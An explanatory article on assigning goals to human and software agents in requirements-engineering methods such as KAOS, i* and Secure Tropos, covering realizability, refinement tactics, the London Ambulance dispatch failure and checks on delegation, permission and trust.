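# Assigning responsibility for goals between humans and AI agents in goal-refinement methods

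## What it means to make an agent responsible for a goal

Goal-oriented requirements engineering is a set of methods for deciding what a new system should do and which part of it should do each task. An analyst writes down the goals of the whole system and breaks them into smaller goals until a single person, device or program could take responsibility for each one. KAOS, short for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied", is a formal method of this kind, in which the analyst can state the goals in logic and prove that meeting the smaller goals is enough to meet the larger one.

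*Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, by Letier and van Lamsweerde, gives the example of an airliner that must have reverse thrust on during landing to slow down. Either the pilot or the autopilot could be responsible for this goal. If the pilot is responsible, the cockpit needs a lever, the landing checklist needs a line, and the airline needs to train people to pull the lever at the right moment, while the flight software has nothing to do. If the autopilot is responsible, the software needs control of the reversers and a sensor from which to infer that the plane is on the runway, because it cannot observe that directly. The pilot then only has to watch, but a faulty sensor could cause the plane to overrun the runway. Although the goal is the same in both designs, almost everything that engineers would have to build, test or teach is different, so Letier and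 van Lamsweerde treat each assignment as a separate proposal for the whole system.

### Goals, refinement and agents

A goal states what the whole system should achieve, maintain or avoid, where the system includes both the software and its surroundings, such as people and devices. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde) gives examples for a train network that range from serving more passengers to delivering an acceleration command on time. Asking "how?" about a goal identifies the smaller goals that contribute to it, and asking "why?" identifies the larger goals it serves.

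An AND-refinement replaces a goal with a set of subgoals that together are enough to ensure it. An OR-refinement lists alternative ways to meet a goal, any one of which is enough. For example, the goal might be for a car to release its handbrake automatically when the driver wants to set off. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives several options, including a button, a spoken command and software that infers the driver's wish by some other means. Each is a different refinement of the same goal and divides responsibility between the driver and the machine differently.

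Refinements also rely on domain properties, which are statements that describe the environment as it is, such as a law of physics or a constraint of the equipment. A goal instead states how things should be. Stakeholders can weaken, trade away or replace a goal but not a domain property, although they can be wrong about what the domain properties are.

A small example shows how the pieces fit. The goal is that train doors stay closed while the train is moving. Van Lamsweerde, in *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, gives the fact about speed and the controller's part, and names the sensors and actuators that have to cooperate. Spelled out in full, the refinement looks like this:

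| Statement | Kind | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| A train is moving exactly when its physical speed is not zero | Domain property | Nobody |
| Whenever the physical speed is not zero, the measured speed is not zero | Expectation | Speed sensor |
| While the measured speed is not zero, the door command is "closed" | Requirement | Train controller software |
| Whenever the door command is "closed", the doors are physically closed | Expectation | Door actuator |

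The rows, read from top to bottom, form a chain of deductions that starts with a moving train and ends with closed doors. The conclusion follows only if every row is included.

The last three rows are leaf goals, meaning goals the analyst has refined far enough to give to one agent. An agent is an active part of the system (a person, a device or a program) that can choose its behaviour to meet a goal. It is a role, so "train driver" is the same agent whoever is driving. Each agent has an interface, which consists of the variables it can observe (called "monitored" in KAOS) and the variables it can set (called "controlled"). No two agents control the same variable, so if two need to, the analyst splits it.

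Under the rule in Respect-IT's *A KAOS Tutorial* (2007), refinement of a goal ends once a single agent is responsible for it. While several agents are still candidates, as with reverse thrust, the model shows alternative assignments, and someone still has to choose between them.

### Requirements and expectations

The "Kind" column of the table shows whether each leaf goal is a requirement or an expectation. A leaf goal is a requirement if its agent is part of the software being built, and an expectation (called an "assumption" in older papers) if its agent is outside that software. Reverse thrust is a requirement in the design that assigns it to the autopilot and an expectation in the design that assigns it to the pilot.

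KAOS papers say that the software cannot enforce an expectation, meaning that nothing the programmers write will make it true. The software can flash a warning at a pilot who has forgotten the reversers, but it cannot make the pilot deploy them. Expectations rely instead on what van Lamsweerde lists as organisational norms, regulations and physical laws. Michael Jackson, a British software engineer whose work shaped much of this vocabulary, similarly calls people "biddable" components because they can be instructed but no causal law guarantees their response.

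Placing an expectation on a person still leaves designers with work to do, but of a different kind. In a library system designed along the lines of Helm and Fickas's *Scare Tactics*, the anti-theft gate and the library patron both have responsibilities. The designers implement the gate by making or buying hardware, and the patron by writing regulations and guidebooks.

Whether a goal is a requirement or an expectation depends on what the project is building. Expectations can apply to devices as well as people, as with the speed sensor, but a team that was also building the sensor's software would count the sensor's goal as a requirement. Similarly, Jackson says that to the developers of an operating system kernel, the other programs on the same computer are part of the environment.

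When a goal is split between software and a human, a safety function can depend on an expectation about what the human will do. Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2003), in *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation*, give the example of emergency cooling in a nuclear plant. The software should signal for safety injection when water pressure drops too low, except during normal start-up or cool-down, when low pressure is no cause for alarm. But the software cannot observe which phase the plant is in. In one solution, a human operator presses a "block" button when the plant enters start-up or cool-down and a "reset" button when it leaves. The software suspends injection on "block" and restores it on "reset".

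The button-pressing goals are expectations and the software's goals are requirements, and the proof that the plant is safe depends on both. Van Lamsweerde and Letier then look for ways the expectations could fail, and find that an operator might press "block" at the wrong time or forget to press "reset". After either mistake, the software would still meet all its requirements, but a real loss of coolant would produce no injection signal.

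### The argument that the pieces add up

With the leaf goals in hand, the analyst still has to show that they deliver what the customer wanted. The standard form of that argument comes from Jackson and Pamela Zave, above all from their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". Zave describes its framework as a way to determine exactly what it means to complete requirements engineering successfully. It comes down to one line:

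D, S ⊢ R

R stands for the requirements, the conditions the customer wants to hold in the world. D stands for the domain properties. S is the specification, which describes only what the machine must do at the interface, with the signals it receives and the switches it controls. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from D and S, with no further knowledge of the environment. In the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a short digest of the 1997 paper, D describes the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it, and R describes the environment as people would like it to be because of the machine.

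A lift makes this concrete. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, starts from a customer who wants the car to rise to a floor and stop there. The software cannot touch the car. All it can do is set the motor's direction, switch the motor on and off, and read a sensor at each floor. The facts in D bridge the gap:

- With the motor on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
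- The sensor at a floor is on while the car is anywhere between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it.
- When the motor goes off during a rise, the car travels another 8 inches and halts.

The specification S can now be very simple, with no mention of the car: set the direction to "up", switch the motor on, wait for the sensor at the chosen floor, and switch the motor off. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The car then coasts 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch short, which is close enough to level.

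If the brakes wear and the car coasts 10 inches instead of 8, the software still behaves as specified, so S is still true, but passengers step out of a car that has stopped an inch and three quarters too high. The fault is in D, so testing the software against its specification would not find it.

A possible real example is the serious incident involving an Airbus A320 landing in the rain at Warsaw. Van Lamsweerde suggests that the plane's designers may have relied on a false domain property, namely that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving on the runway. On a wet runway, a plane can aquaplane, sliding without its wheels turning.

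Van Lamsweerde also requires the statements on the left of the ⊢ to be consistent with one another. Contradictory premises imply everything, including R, so someone could "prove" a useless design correct from careless assumptions.

KAOS uses the same argument with other words, and the overlap is a common source of confusion. What Zave and Jackson call a requirement is a goal in KAOS, and their specification corresponds to what KAOS calls requirements on the software. KAOS also takes the expectations out of D and gives them their own place, so that the line becomes

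R, E, D ⊢ G

where R now means the software's requirements, E the expectations, D the domain properties and G the goal. Separating E from D is useful because the remedies differ. If a domain property turns out to be false, the analyst has misdescribed the world and must correct the description and whatever rested on it. If an expectation fails, some agent did not do its part, and the remedy may be training, a new procedure or a different agent.

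The analyst can also use the formula to check the list of responsibilities. A set of requirements is complete if, together with the expectations and domain properties, it entails every goal the analyst has identified. A requirement that is not used in proving any of these goals serves none of them, and the analyst can ask why it is there.

### Responsibility as a restriction on behaviour

In KAOS, to be responsible for a goal is to be under a duty to restrict one's behaviour so that the goal holds. Letier and van Lamsweerde write this as

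RUN(ag) ⊆ HIST(G)

A history is a sequence of system states over time. HIST(G) is the set of all histories that the goal G allows, and RUN(ag) is the set of all histories that the agent's behavior can generate. Under the rule, every history in RUN(ag) must also be in HIST(G).

One example is the controller of a pump in a mine. The controller monitors a high-water signal and controls the pump switch, and its goal is that whenever the signal is on, the switch is on at the next step. It meets its responsibility only if there is no possible run, however rare, in which the signal is on and the switch is off at the next step. Whether an agent can meet a goal at all, given what it monitors and controls, is a separate question, called realizability in KAOS.

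This idea of responsibility goes back to a 1987 paper by Martin Feather, who derived the design of a lift from the demands that the system as a whole never carry passengers further from their destinations and never delay them unnecessarily. Helm and Fickas explain that an agent with a responsibility must meet it regardless of what the other agents do. If the lift alone is responsible for never carrying anyone the wrong way, two passengers going in opposite directions can force it to break one of the two demands by getting in. If it moves, it carries one of them the wrong way, and if it waits, it delays them both. One way to avoid this is to give the passengers some of the responsibility, for instance by expecting them not to board a lift heading away from their floor.

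Respect-IT dates KAOS to a 1990 cooperation between the University of Oregon, where Fickas worked, and the University of Louvain. *Goal-directed concept acquisition in requirements elicitation* (Dardenne, Fickas and van Lamsweerde, 1991) describes an early version in which goals drive the building of the model, and the three published a fuller account in 1993. Van Lamsweerde traces the KAOS notion of responsibility to Feather's work, and says that Jackson's account of the interface between machine and world led to the realizability test. Two related methods, i* and Tropos, start from relations between agents. The i* method records which agent depends on which other for a goal, a task or a resource, and Tropos extends i* to the later stages of software development.

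Responsibility in this sense is a duty to behave in a certain way, and an autopilot can have it as well as a pilot. Accountability means having to answer for the outcome when a goal fails, and an agent can be responsible for a goal without being accountable for it.

### Learned agents, competence and compliance

The agents discussed so far have been people, devices and written programs. A learned agent's behaviour comes from training instead of a written program. An example is a language model that reads a customer's email, looks up the order and issues a refund. If the model is part of the software being built, its leaf goals are requirements by the definition above. An engineer can instruct it, much as one would brief a pilot, but cannot read the rules that produce its behaviour and check them against the goal, because nobody wrote those rules down.

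An agent can fail to meet its goal through a lack of competence or a lack of compliance. Competence is how reliably the agent meets the goals it pursues. Compliance is whether it pursues the goal it was assigned, within the limits it was given.

Two taxi drivers are each asked to take the shortest route to the station. The first, who moved to the city last week, tries to find it but takes two wrong turns and arrives late. The second has driven the same streets for twenty years and knows the shortest route, but takes a longer one to increase the fare. The first driver lacks competence, and the second lacks compliance. Realizability does not distinguish them, because both can see the road and control the car. The outcome does not distinguish them either, because the passenger pays too much and misses the train in both cases. A better map would help only the first driver.

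## Checking whether an agent can carry a goal, and refining it until one can

Some agents cannot achieve the goals assigned to them. A program that must start a pump when water rises will fail, however well it is written, if it cannot sense the water. The goal is then not realizable by that program. Letier and van Lamsweerde formally defined realizability in 2002 and catalogued ways to refine goals that an agent cannot realize.

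### A model of the agent

Letier and van Lamsweerde describe an agent by its interface, its behaviour and the goals it is responsible for. In the mine example, a high-water sensor monitors the water level and controls the high-water signal. The pump controller monitors that signal and a matching low-water signal. Any number of agents can monitor the same variable, but only one can control it, since otherwise two agents could set the pump switch to different positions at once.

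The behaviour is a transition system. An initial condition limits the starting values of the agent's controlled variables. At every later step, a "next state" relation determines which values the agent may give them, based on everything the agent has monitored and done so far. The relation can allow several options but always allows at least one. An agent that reads an input at one step can react to it only at the following step, which will matter for some goals.

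RUN(ag) contains the histories in which the agent's own variables follow its transition system and everything else can change in any way. The responsibility rule, RUN(ag) ⊆ HIST(G), therefore requires the agent to ensure G whatever the rest of the system does.

The definition of realizability uses the same two sets. A goal G is realizable by an agent ag if and only if there is a transition system ⟨Init, Next⟩ with

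Init ⊆ State(Ctrl(ag))

Next ⊆ Path(Mon(ag) ∪ Ctrl(ag)) × State(Ctrl(ag))

such that

RUN(ag) = HIST(G)

Mon(ag) and Ctrl(ag) are the agent's monitored and controlled variables. State(V) is the set of all combinations of values that the variables in V can take, and Path(V) is the set of all sequences of those combinations. In words, the agent must have some way to behave, using only what it can observe and set, that permits exactly the histories the goal permits.

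### Why the pump may not run all the time

The responsibility rule has a ⊆ where the definition of realizability has an equals sign. Three similar goals for the pump controller show why.

| Goal | Can the controller realize it? |
|---|---|
| Whenever the high-water signal is on, the pump switch is on at the next step | Yes |
| Whenever the water is high, the pump motor is on at the next step | No: it can neither observe the water nor control the motor |
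| Whenever the water is high, the pump switch is on at the next step | No: it controls the switch but cannot observe the water |

The goal about high water and the pump switch has a loophole. If the controller kept the switch on permanently, the switch would be on whenever the water was high. Every run of the controller would then be in HIST(G), so a test based on ⊆ would accept the assignment.

A controller that never switches the pump off does not satisfy the equality, because HIST(G) also contains histories in which the water is low and the switch is off. No other behaviour would give an exact match either. If a controller cannot observe the water and sometimes switches the pump off, it could do so while the water is high. It can meet the goal only by being more restrictive than the goal requires.

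The equals sign keeps an analyst from accidentally specifying a pump that never stops. An analyst who wants such a pump can still write "the switch is always on" as a separate goal. The controller can realize that goal, and anyone reading the model can see that the pump will run even in a dry mine.

The equality only has to hold for some possible behaviour of the agent. Its actual behaviour can be stricter, and usually will be if it has several goals. For example, if the pump controller must also switch off when the low-water signal comes on, it will have less freedom than either goal alone would allow. Once the test has shown that a suitable behaviour exists, a programmer can then write a program that behaves that way. If the agent is learned, knowing that such a behaviour exists doesn't help much in predicting what training will produce.

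Martín Abadi, Leslie Lamport and Pierre Wolper defined realizable specifications for programs in 1989. Their definition requires only inclusion and does not refer explicitly to what an agent monitors and controls.

### Five reasons why an agent cannot realize a goal

Letier and van Lamsweerde proved that an agent cannot realize a goal if and only if at least one of five conditions holds. An analyst can look for these conditions in the goal itself, instead of ruling out every transition system the agent might have, as a proof from the definition would require.

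The first step in checking the conditions is to divide the goal's variables into a set C, which the goal should constrain, and a set M, which contains the rest. In the goal "whenever the water is high, the pump motor is on at the next step", the pump motor is in C and the water level is in M.

Each condition has its own tactics for refining the goal. A tactic includes a precondition, a refinement pattern and advice on when to use it. Letier and van Lamsweerde proved the patterns correct, so an analyst who applies one does not have to repeat the proof.

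A goal suffers from lack of monitorability if M contains a variable that the agent neither monitors nor controls, such as the water level for the pump controller. The analyst can extend the agent's interface to include the variable, or find another variable that can act as its image. Using an image splits the goal into the original goal, rewritten in terms of the image, and an accuracy goal, which requires the image to match the original variable. In the mine, the high-water signal is an image of the water being high. The controller has to switch the pump on when the signal is on, and the sensor has to make the signal match the water level.

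Software often needs a whole record, not just one signal. Suppose a hospital program must raise an alarm at a patient's bed when the patient's pulse leaves the safe range. The program cannot directly observe the pulse, the patient's safe range or which bed the patient is in. The tactic here is to introduce a tracking object, an internal record of each patient containing those three items. The refined goals are that every patient has exactly one record, that the record matches the patient, and that an alarm goes off at the recorded bed when the recorded pulse is outside the recorded range. If somebody moves a patient without updating the record, the program can meet its own goal and still send a nurse to the wrong bed.

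Lack of controllability is the mirror image: C contains a variable that the agent does not control. The pump controller can set the switch but not the motor, so the analyst adds an actuation goal, that the motor runs when the switch is on, and gives it to the motor. Another tactic is to find a milestone between the starting condition and the target. The goal

P ⇒ ◊ T

means that whenever P holds, T will hold at some later time. With a milestone A in between, it splits into

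P ⇒ ◊ A and A ⇒ ◊ T

In the hospital example, P is a dangerous pulse and T is a nurse attending to the patient. A program can't make a nurse go to the bed, so the alarm serves as a milestone between P and T. The program is responsible for raising the alarm when the pulse is dangerous, and the nurse is responsible for attending to the patient when the alarm sounds.

The gate at a railway crossing illustrates a goal that refers to the future. The gate must be open whenever no train will be in the crossing during the next *d* units of time. The controller's actions would therefore have to depend on where trains will be later, but a transition system's actions can depend only on the past. The catalogue includes an anticipation pattern for such problems. For example, if all trains travel at the same known speed, "no train will be in the crossing during the next *d* units" is equivalent to "no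 train is within a certain distance now", which trackside sensors can detect. If train speeds vary unpredictably, no present condition is exactly equivalent, and the analyst may have to accept a weaker goal.

Letier and van Lamsweerde also count a goal as referring to the future if it makes a controlled variable depend on the current value of a monitored one. They call this a synchronization problem, and their example is the goal that train doors are closed whenever the train is moving. A controller that detects movement at one step can close the doors only at the next. Refining this goal into leaf goals for a speed sensor, a controller and a door actuator leaves the same problem in all three, because each requires an output to match an input at the same instant. One remedy is to let each output depend on the previous value of its input, which allows a short delay. If the train must never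 move with open doors, even briefly, the controller can close the doors before letting the train start.

External unachievability means that circumstances outside the agent's control can make the goal impossible. Suppose a dispatcher must mobilise an available ambulance from the same sector of the city as the incident within three minutes of a report. If every ambulance in the sector is busy for those three minutes, the dispatcher cannot meet the goal. The analyst can tolerate this case by weakening the goal so that it applies only when an ambulance is available. For a safety goal whose failure would be intolerable, the analyst instead prevents the case by adding a goal that every sector always has an available ambulance. The dispatcher's goal still applies only when an ambulance is available, and the analyst has to find an agent for the new goal.

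A goal with no deadline has the problem of unbounded achievement. As written above, the hospital program must raise the alarm "at some later time", so it could wait a minute, a day or a year, and there would be no moment at which it had failed. Such a goal is unrealizable because of the equality in the definition. A transition system restricts behaviour one step at a time, so if it always permits one more step of delay, it also permits endless delay, which the goal forbids. A system that forbids delay beyond some point is stricter than the goal. The remedy is to add a time limit or to replace "at some later time" with "at the next step".

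The list of five conditions is complete, because if none of them holds, one can construct a suitable transition system from the goal. The catalogue has tactics for every condition, but Letier and van Lamsweerde collected these from published specifications and industrial case studies, and they expect that there are others.

An analyst may also want to use a refinement that does not come from the catalogue. van Lamsweerde, in *Requirements Engineering*, describes a tool for checking one. It searches for a history that satisfies

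G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ ∧ Dom ∧ ¬G

where G₁ to Gₙ are the subgoals, Dom is the domain properties and G is the parent goal. Such a history is a counterexample, because everything in the refinement holds and the parent goal still fails. In a railway example with one subgoal missing, the tool found a train that went back to the previous block of track instead of waiting for the signal to change to "go". The search covers only histories up to a length that the user chooses, so finding no counterexample is not a full proof.

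### Reverse thrust

The goal of having reverse thrust on during landing needs two rounds of refinement before the autopilot can take part of it. In logic, the goal is

MovingOnRunway ⇒ ○ ReverseThrustEnabled

where ○ means "at the next step". Since the autopilot cannot monitor movement on the runway, the analyst uses the turning of the wheels as an image of it, which relies on the assumption that the two always go together. But the autopilot cannot directly monitor the wheels either, so the analyst repeats the tactic with a pulse from a wheel sensor. Letier and van Lamsweerde end up with three statements.

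| Statement | Who or what it depends on |
|---|---|
| MovingOnRunway ⇔ WheelsTurning | The environment |
| WheelsTurning ⇔ WheelsPulseOn | Wheel sensor |
| WheelsPulseOn ⇒ ○ ReverseThrustEnabled | Autopilot |

Letier and van Lamsweerde describe the sensor's goal as realizable, although it requires the pulse to match the wheels at the same instant, which is strictly the synchronization problem again. A real sensor would need the catalogue's variant of the accuracy goal that allows for tolerances and delays.

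The assumption about the wheels is a more serious weakness because it is false when the plane aquaplanes. The sensor then correctly gives no pulse, so the autopilot has no duty to enable reverse thrust, and the plane may not slow down in time even though neither agent has failed in its responsibility. *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* points out that the same thing can happen if the wheels are not out or something blocks them. It adds that this list of three obstacles is complete only if a moving plane's wheels always turn when none of the three is present, which is a further fact about planes that somebody has to know.

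The realizability test would not reveal any of these obstacles, because it checks whether an agent could meet its goal with the variables in its interface, but not whether those variables reliably reflect the world.

The second half of the assumption is that turning wheels mean the plane is on the runway. The goal of enabling reverse thrust *only* on the runway depends on this half, but the landing goal does not. Van Lamsweerde recommends checking the converse of a goal to find missing goals of this kind, and uses reverse thrust as an example. Without the converse, an autopilot that kept reverse thrust on for the whole flight would satisfy the landing goal, much as the pump that never stops satisfies the goal about high water.

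### Dispatching ambulances in London

The tactics can also divide a goal among many people and machines. Letier and van Lamsweerde's main example is the London Ambulance Service, whose new computerised dispatch system failed in the autumn of 1992. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes how dispatch worked before that system. A control assistant took the emergency call, wrote the details on a form and looked up the location in a map book. A conveyor belt carried the form to a colleague, who looked for duplicate calls and passed the form to the resource allocator for that part of London. The allocator chose an ambulance, using reports relayed by a radio operator. A despatcher then telephoned the ambulance station, or had the radio operator contact the crew if they were already on the road.

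Under the standards of the time, all this was supposed to take no more than 3 minutes, and an ambulance was supposed to arrive within 14 minutes of the call. That left 11 minutes for the drive. The goal that Letier and van Lamsweerde refine is to mobilise, within 3 minutes of an urgent call, an available ambulance that can reach the scene within 11 minutes. Slightly simplified, it is

Reporting(c, inc) ⇒ ◊≤3m ∃ amb: Mobilized(amb) ∧ amb.Destination = inc.Location ∧ ● (Available(amb) ∧ TimeDist(amb.Location, inc.Location) ≤ 11)

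Here c is a call, inc is the incident and amb is an ambulance. The symbol ◊≤3m means "within 3 minutes", and ● means "at the previous step", so the ambulance must be free and close enough just before it is mobilised.

The dispatch software cannot realize this goal. It cannot monitor where the incident is, where the ambulances are or which of them are free. It also cannot control whether an ambulance sets off or where the crew takes it. Finally, there may be no free ambulance within 11 minutes of the scene, which would make the goal impossible for any dispatcher.

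The refinement deals with these problems in four steps:

1. A tracking object, the incident form, takes the place of the incident. A control assistant has to fill in a form for every urgent call within *f* minutes and record the right location on it.
2. An allocation order serves as a milestone between the form and the ambulance setting off. Somebody or something must issue the order within *g* minutes of the form being ready, and the crew must set off within *h* minutes of the order.
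3. A new goal, that there is always an available ambulance within 11 minutes of every location, prevents the impossible case. The allocation goal gets an exception for when there is no such ambulance.
4. A second kind of tracking object, a record of each ambulance's location and availability, takes the place of the ambulances themselves.

The whole chain meets the 3-minute limit only if *f* + *g* + *h* is at most 3, so a slow control assistant leaves less time for the software and the crew.

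After the fourth step, the dispatch software can realize what remains of the allocation goal, because the form and the records are both in the computer. The table shows the resulting division of work, including van Lamsweerde and Letier's goal for the drive.

| Goal | Agent |
|---|---|
| Fill in an accurate form for every urgent call | Control assistant |
| Choose a suitable ambulance using the form and the ambulance records, and issue an order | Dispatch software |
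| Set off for the location in the order | Ambulance crew |
| Reach the scene within 11 minutes of mobilisation, if the ambulance starts close enough | Ambulance crew |
| Keep the records of ambulance location and availability accurate | Needs further refinement among several agents |
| Always have an available ambulance within 11 minutes of every location | Needs further refinement |

The software's goal is a requirement, and the goals of the control assistant and the crew are expectations. The software cannot achieve the goal of always having an ambulance nearby, because that depends on how many ambulances the service has and how busy they are. In early 1993 the service had 305 emergency ambulances for an area of just over 600 square miles.

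The goal for the drive also shows how much the realizability test depends on the interface the analyst writes down. If the model lists arrival at the scene as something the crew controls, the crew passes the test. But the ambulance can still break down, get stuck in traffic or get lost in an unfamiliar area, all of which van Lamsweerde and Letier derive as obstacles. The software made some of these more likely because it sent the nearest ambulance it could find anywhere in London instead of keeping crews in their own division, so crews increasingly had to drive through areas they did not know.

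On 26 October 1992, the service switched to fully computerised dispatch. A call taker could now accept the computer's choice of ambulance if it was within 11 minutes of the incident, and a human allocator handled the other cases. The system needed almost perfect information about where the ambulances were and which were free, but did not get it. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry team found many possible reasons, including radio blackspots and crews who sometimes failed to press the buttons that reported their status or took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. During the earlier trials, an error in a formula had caused the system to miss every 53rd vehicle.

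As calls came in, the records got worse. The computer sent several ambulances to the same incident or overlooked the closest one. Staff faced a growing queue of error messages, which slowed the system further. People who were still waiting called again, and the average wait for someone to answer the phone peaked at around 10 minutes.

The inquiry team believed that most of the bad allocations were due to wrong information about the vehicles, not to errors in the allocation routine. The software had faults, including two that the service had rated as severe, but the team concluded that on 26 and 27 October the computer system "did what it had been designed to do". In KAOS terms, the main failure was in the accuracy goals for the ambulance records, which refinement turns into separate goals that need agents. This is only modest evidence for the method, however, because van Lamsweerde and Letier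 reconstructed the goals from the inquiry's report, after the causes of the failure were known.

The events also show what can change when a leaf goal moves from a person to a program. In the months before the switch, human allocators chose the ambulances with the computer's help. They worked with radio operators, kept paper records, and could correct a vehicle's status or override the computer's suggestion. On 26 October, the service separated the allocators from the radio operators, took away the paper records, and relied on the computer's proposals. The allocation goal was much the same, but the accuracy of the records now mattered more, and staff had fewer ways to find errors and were less able to correct them.

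### Many assignments and no ranking

Applying the tactics still takes knowledge and judgement. The analyst has to think of the milestone or the image, and often has to adjust the formal definitions that a pattern produces. When a goal has several problems, the analyst also has to choose which to tackle first. Letier and van Lamsweerde often changed the order while working on the ambulance system and a train control system. They reached the same requirements each time, though through different intermediate goals, and eventually chose the order that made the model easiest to understand. They also say that the tactics let them build large models much faster than before, but this is their impression and not the result of a controlled comparison.

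The tactics can leave the analyst with many possible assignments. For the accuracy of the ambulance records alone, Letier and van Lamsweerde list the ambulance staff, the radio operator, the mobile data terminal in the vehicle, the automatic tracking system and the dispatch software as possible agents. A crew that presses a button may forget to do so, and a tracking system may lose its signal between tall buildings. Both designs can pass the realizability test, which does not measure how often either would fail or what it would cost. Letier and van Lamsweerde state that their techniques generate alternatives but do not help evaluate them or select the best one. KAOS later gained separate scoring methods for this.

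## Recording who owns a goal, who may delegate it and who answers for it

A KAOS goal model shows which agent must meet each goal, but usually not whose goal it is. In the ambulance example, the crew must set off when the order arrives. The model does not record who wants them to go, who gave them permission to take the vehicle, or who must answer to the caller if no ambulance comes. Several related methods can record these facts.

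### Depending on another actor

An i* model starts with actors who want things and depend on one another to get them. Yu, in *Towards Modelling and Reasoning Support for Early-Phase Requirements Engineering* (1997), uses the example of an office that introduces a program for scheduling meetings. Slightly simplified, the main dependencies are:

- Meeting initiator → *the meeting is scheduled* (goal) → scheduling program
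- Scheduling program → *enter the range of dates* (task) → meeting initiator
- Scheduling program → *agreement to the proposed date* (resource) → participant
- Meeting initiator → *attend the meeting* (goal) → participant
- Meeting initiator → *assurance of attendance* (quality) → important participant

In each line, the actor on the left depends on the actor on the right for the thing in the middle. The *iStar 2.0 Language Guide* (Dalpiaz, Franch and Horkoff, 2016), which sets out a common core for the many dialects of i*, calls these the depender, the dependee and the dependum.

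The word in brackets determines how much freedom the dependee has. With a goal or a quality, the dependee can choose how to achieve it. With a task, the dependee must follow a prescribed procedure, so the initiator must enter the dates in the way the program requires. With a resource, the dependee only has to supply something. A participant asked to agree to a date must give the program an answer, and if the answer is no, the program has to look for another date.

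Depending on the program makes the initiator vulnerable. The initiator no longer has to collect everyone's dates, but has no meeting if the program fails. The initiator also still depends directly on the participants to attend, because the program has no stake in whether they do. KAOS would model attendance as an expectation on the participants, but would not show that the initiator is the one who loses if they stay away.

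An i* model can also record why a dependency exists by linking it to something the depender wants. An analyst can then trace a failure through the model to the people it would hurt.

### Ownership, permission and trust

Tropos uses the same dependencies as i*. Giorgini, Massacci and colleagues (2005), in *Modeling Security Requirements Through Ownership, Permission and Delegation*, point out that such a dependency combines handing a job to another actor with trusting that actor to do it. While studying how Italian public bodies complied with privacy law, they found that organisations often have to hand work to actors they do not trust, such as a new outside contractor. Their extension, Secure Tropos, therefore records delegation and trust separately.

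Their running example is set in a university. Bob is a student, Sam manages the student IT system, and Alice is an administrator who needs data on student performance. The model distinguishes four relations:

- **Ownership.** Bob owns his academic record, although it sits on Sam's servers. An owner has full authority over who may use a thing and how.
- **Delegation of permission.** Bob allows Sam to give out information from the record as long as it does not reveal who Bob is. Sam may do *at most* this, and does not have to do anything.
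- **Delegation of execution.** Alice gives Sam the job of supplying the data. Sam must do *at least* this.
- **Trust.** This is a belief that one actor has about another, whether or not there is any delegation between them.

The same distinction applies to the language model that issues refunds. The shop delegates execution when it tells the model to settle valid claims, and delegates permission when it lets the model pay out up to a certain amount. A model that refunds nobody fails to carry out the task, even though it stays within its permission.

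Trust comes in the same two kinds, trust of execution and trust of permission. Bert, another student, needs advice from a professor, Paul. He may fear that the advice will be bad, which is a lack of trust of execution, or that Paul will misuse the personal data Bert must give him, which is a lack of trust of permission. Trust of execution can rest on skill, commitment or both, so it covers competence and part of compliance. Trust of permission concerns whether the trusted person stays within the limits of what was permitted.

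The two kinds also behave differently when an analyst refines a goal. If Alice trusts Sam to do a whole job, the model lets her trust him to do each part. If she trusts him with permission for one part, the model lets her trust him with permission for the whole, because someone who stays within the narrow limits of one part also stays within the wider limits of the job.

### Checking a chain of delegation

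Giorgini and colleagues wrote the relations as logical rules, so that a program can search a model for problems. The checks below use slightly simplified names. S is a goal, task or resource, "exec" stands for execution and "perm" for permission.

| Check | In words |
|---|---|
| requests(A, S) ⇒ canSatisfy(A, S) | If A wants S, the job reaches someone able to do it |
| requests(A, S) ⇒ canExecute(A, S) | That actor also has permission to do it |
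| requests(A, S) ⇒ confident(A, S) | A also trusts the actor who ends up with the job |
| delegates(exec, A, B, S) ⇒ trusts(exec, A, B, S) | A gives jobs only to actors A trusts to do them |
| delegates(perm, A, B, S) ⇒ trusts(perm, A, B, S) | A gives permission only to actors A trusts not to exceed it |
| shouldDo(A, S) ⇒ not delegates(exec, A, B, S) | An actor who has the job and is able to do it does not pass it on |
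| owns(A, S) ⇒ not delegates(perm, B, A, S) | Nobody gives an owner permission for the owner's own property |
| owns(A, S) ⇒ ownerConfident(A, S) | The owner's permission travels only to trusted actors |
| owns(A, S) ⇒ permissionNeeded(A, S) | The owner's permission reaches someone who needs it to do S |

Two more checks are variants of these. One tests confidence without permission, and the other combines the last two rows. Delegation and trust can both pass through intermediaries. The program treats a statement as false if it cannot derive it, so an actor whom nobody has recorded as trusted counts as untrusted.

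Now suppose that another professor, Peter, wants Bert's personal data and gives the job of providing it to Carol. Carol is able to provide it, but Bert has given permission only to Sam. The relevant rules are:

shouldDo(B, S) ← delegates(exec, A, B, S) ∧ provides(B, S)

hasPermission(B, S) ← owns(B, S)

hasPermission(B, S) ← delegates(perm, A, B, S) ∧ hasPermission(A, S)

canExecute(B, S) ← shouldDo(B, S) ∧ hasPermission(B, S)

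canExecute(A, S) ← delegates(exec, A, B, S) ∧ canExecute(B, S)

The arrow means that the left side holds if the right side does. Carol should do S because Peter gave her the job and she is able to do it. But she does not own the data, and no chain of permission leads from Bert to her, so hasPermission(Carol, S) is false. This makes canExecute false for Carol, and therefore for Peter, who can get the data only through her. The model fails the second check in the table because Peter wants S and cannot get it.

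Choosing Carol passes the first check because she is able to do the job. A realizability test in KAOS could miss the problem for the same reason. Carol looks like a good choice unless the analyst has included permissions in the goals or the interface.

Peter can ask Bert to give Carol permission, or he can give the job to Sam, who already has permission. Paul, the professor Bert distrusts, gives the job to Sam. If Paul does not trust Sam to deliver, his model passes the permission check but fails the confidence check. Giorgini and colleagues propose monitoring as a remedy. If Paul trusts somebody else to watch Sam, he can count Sam as trusted under the rules. If Sam passes the job on, the monitoring has to extend to the next person. The monitor may also need permission to see the data, and the analyst has to check that permission too.

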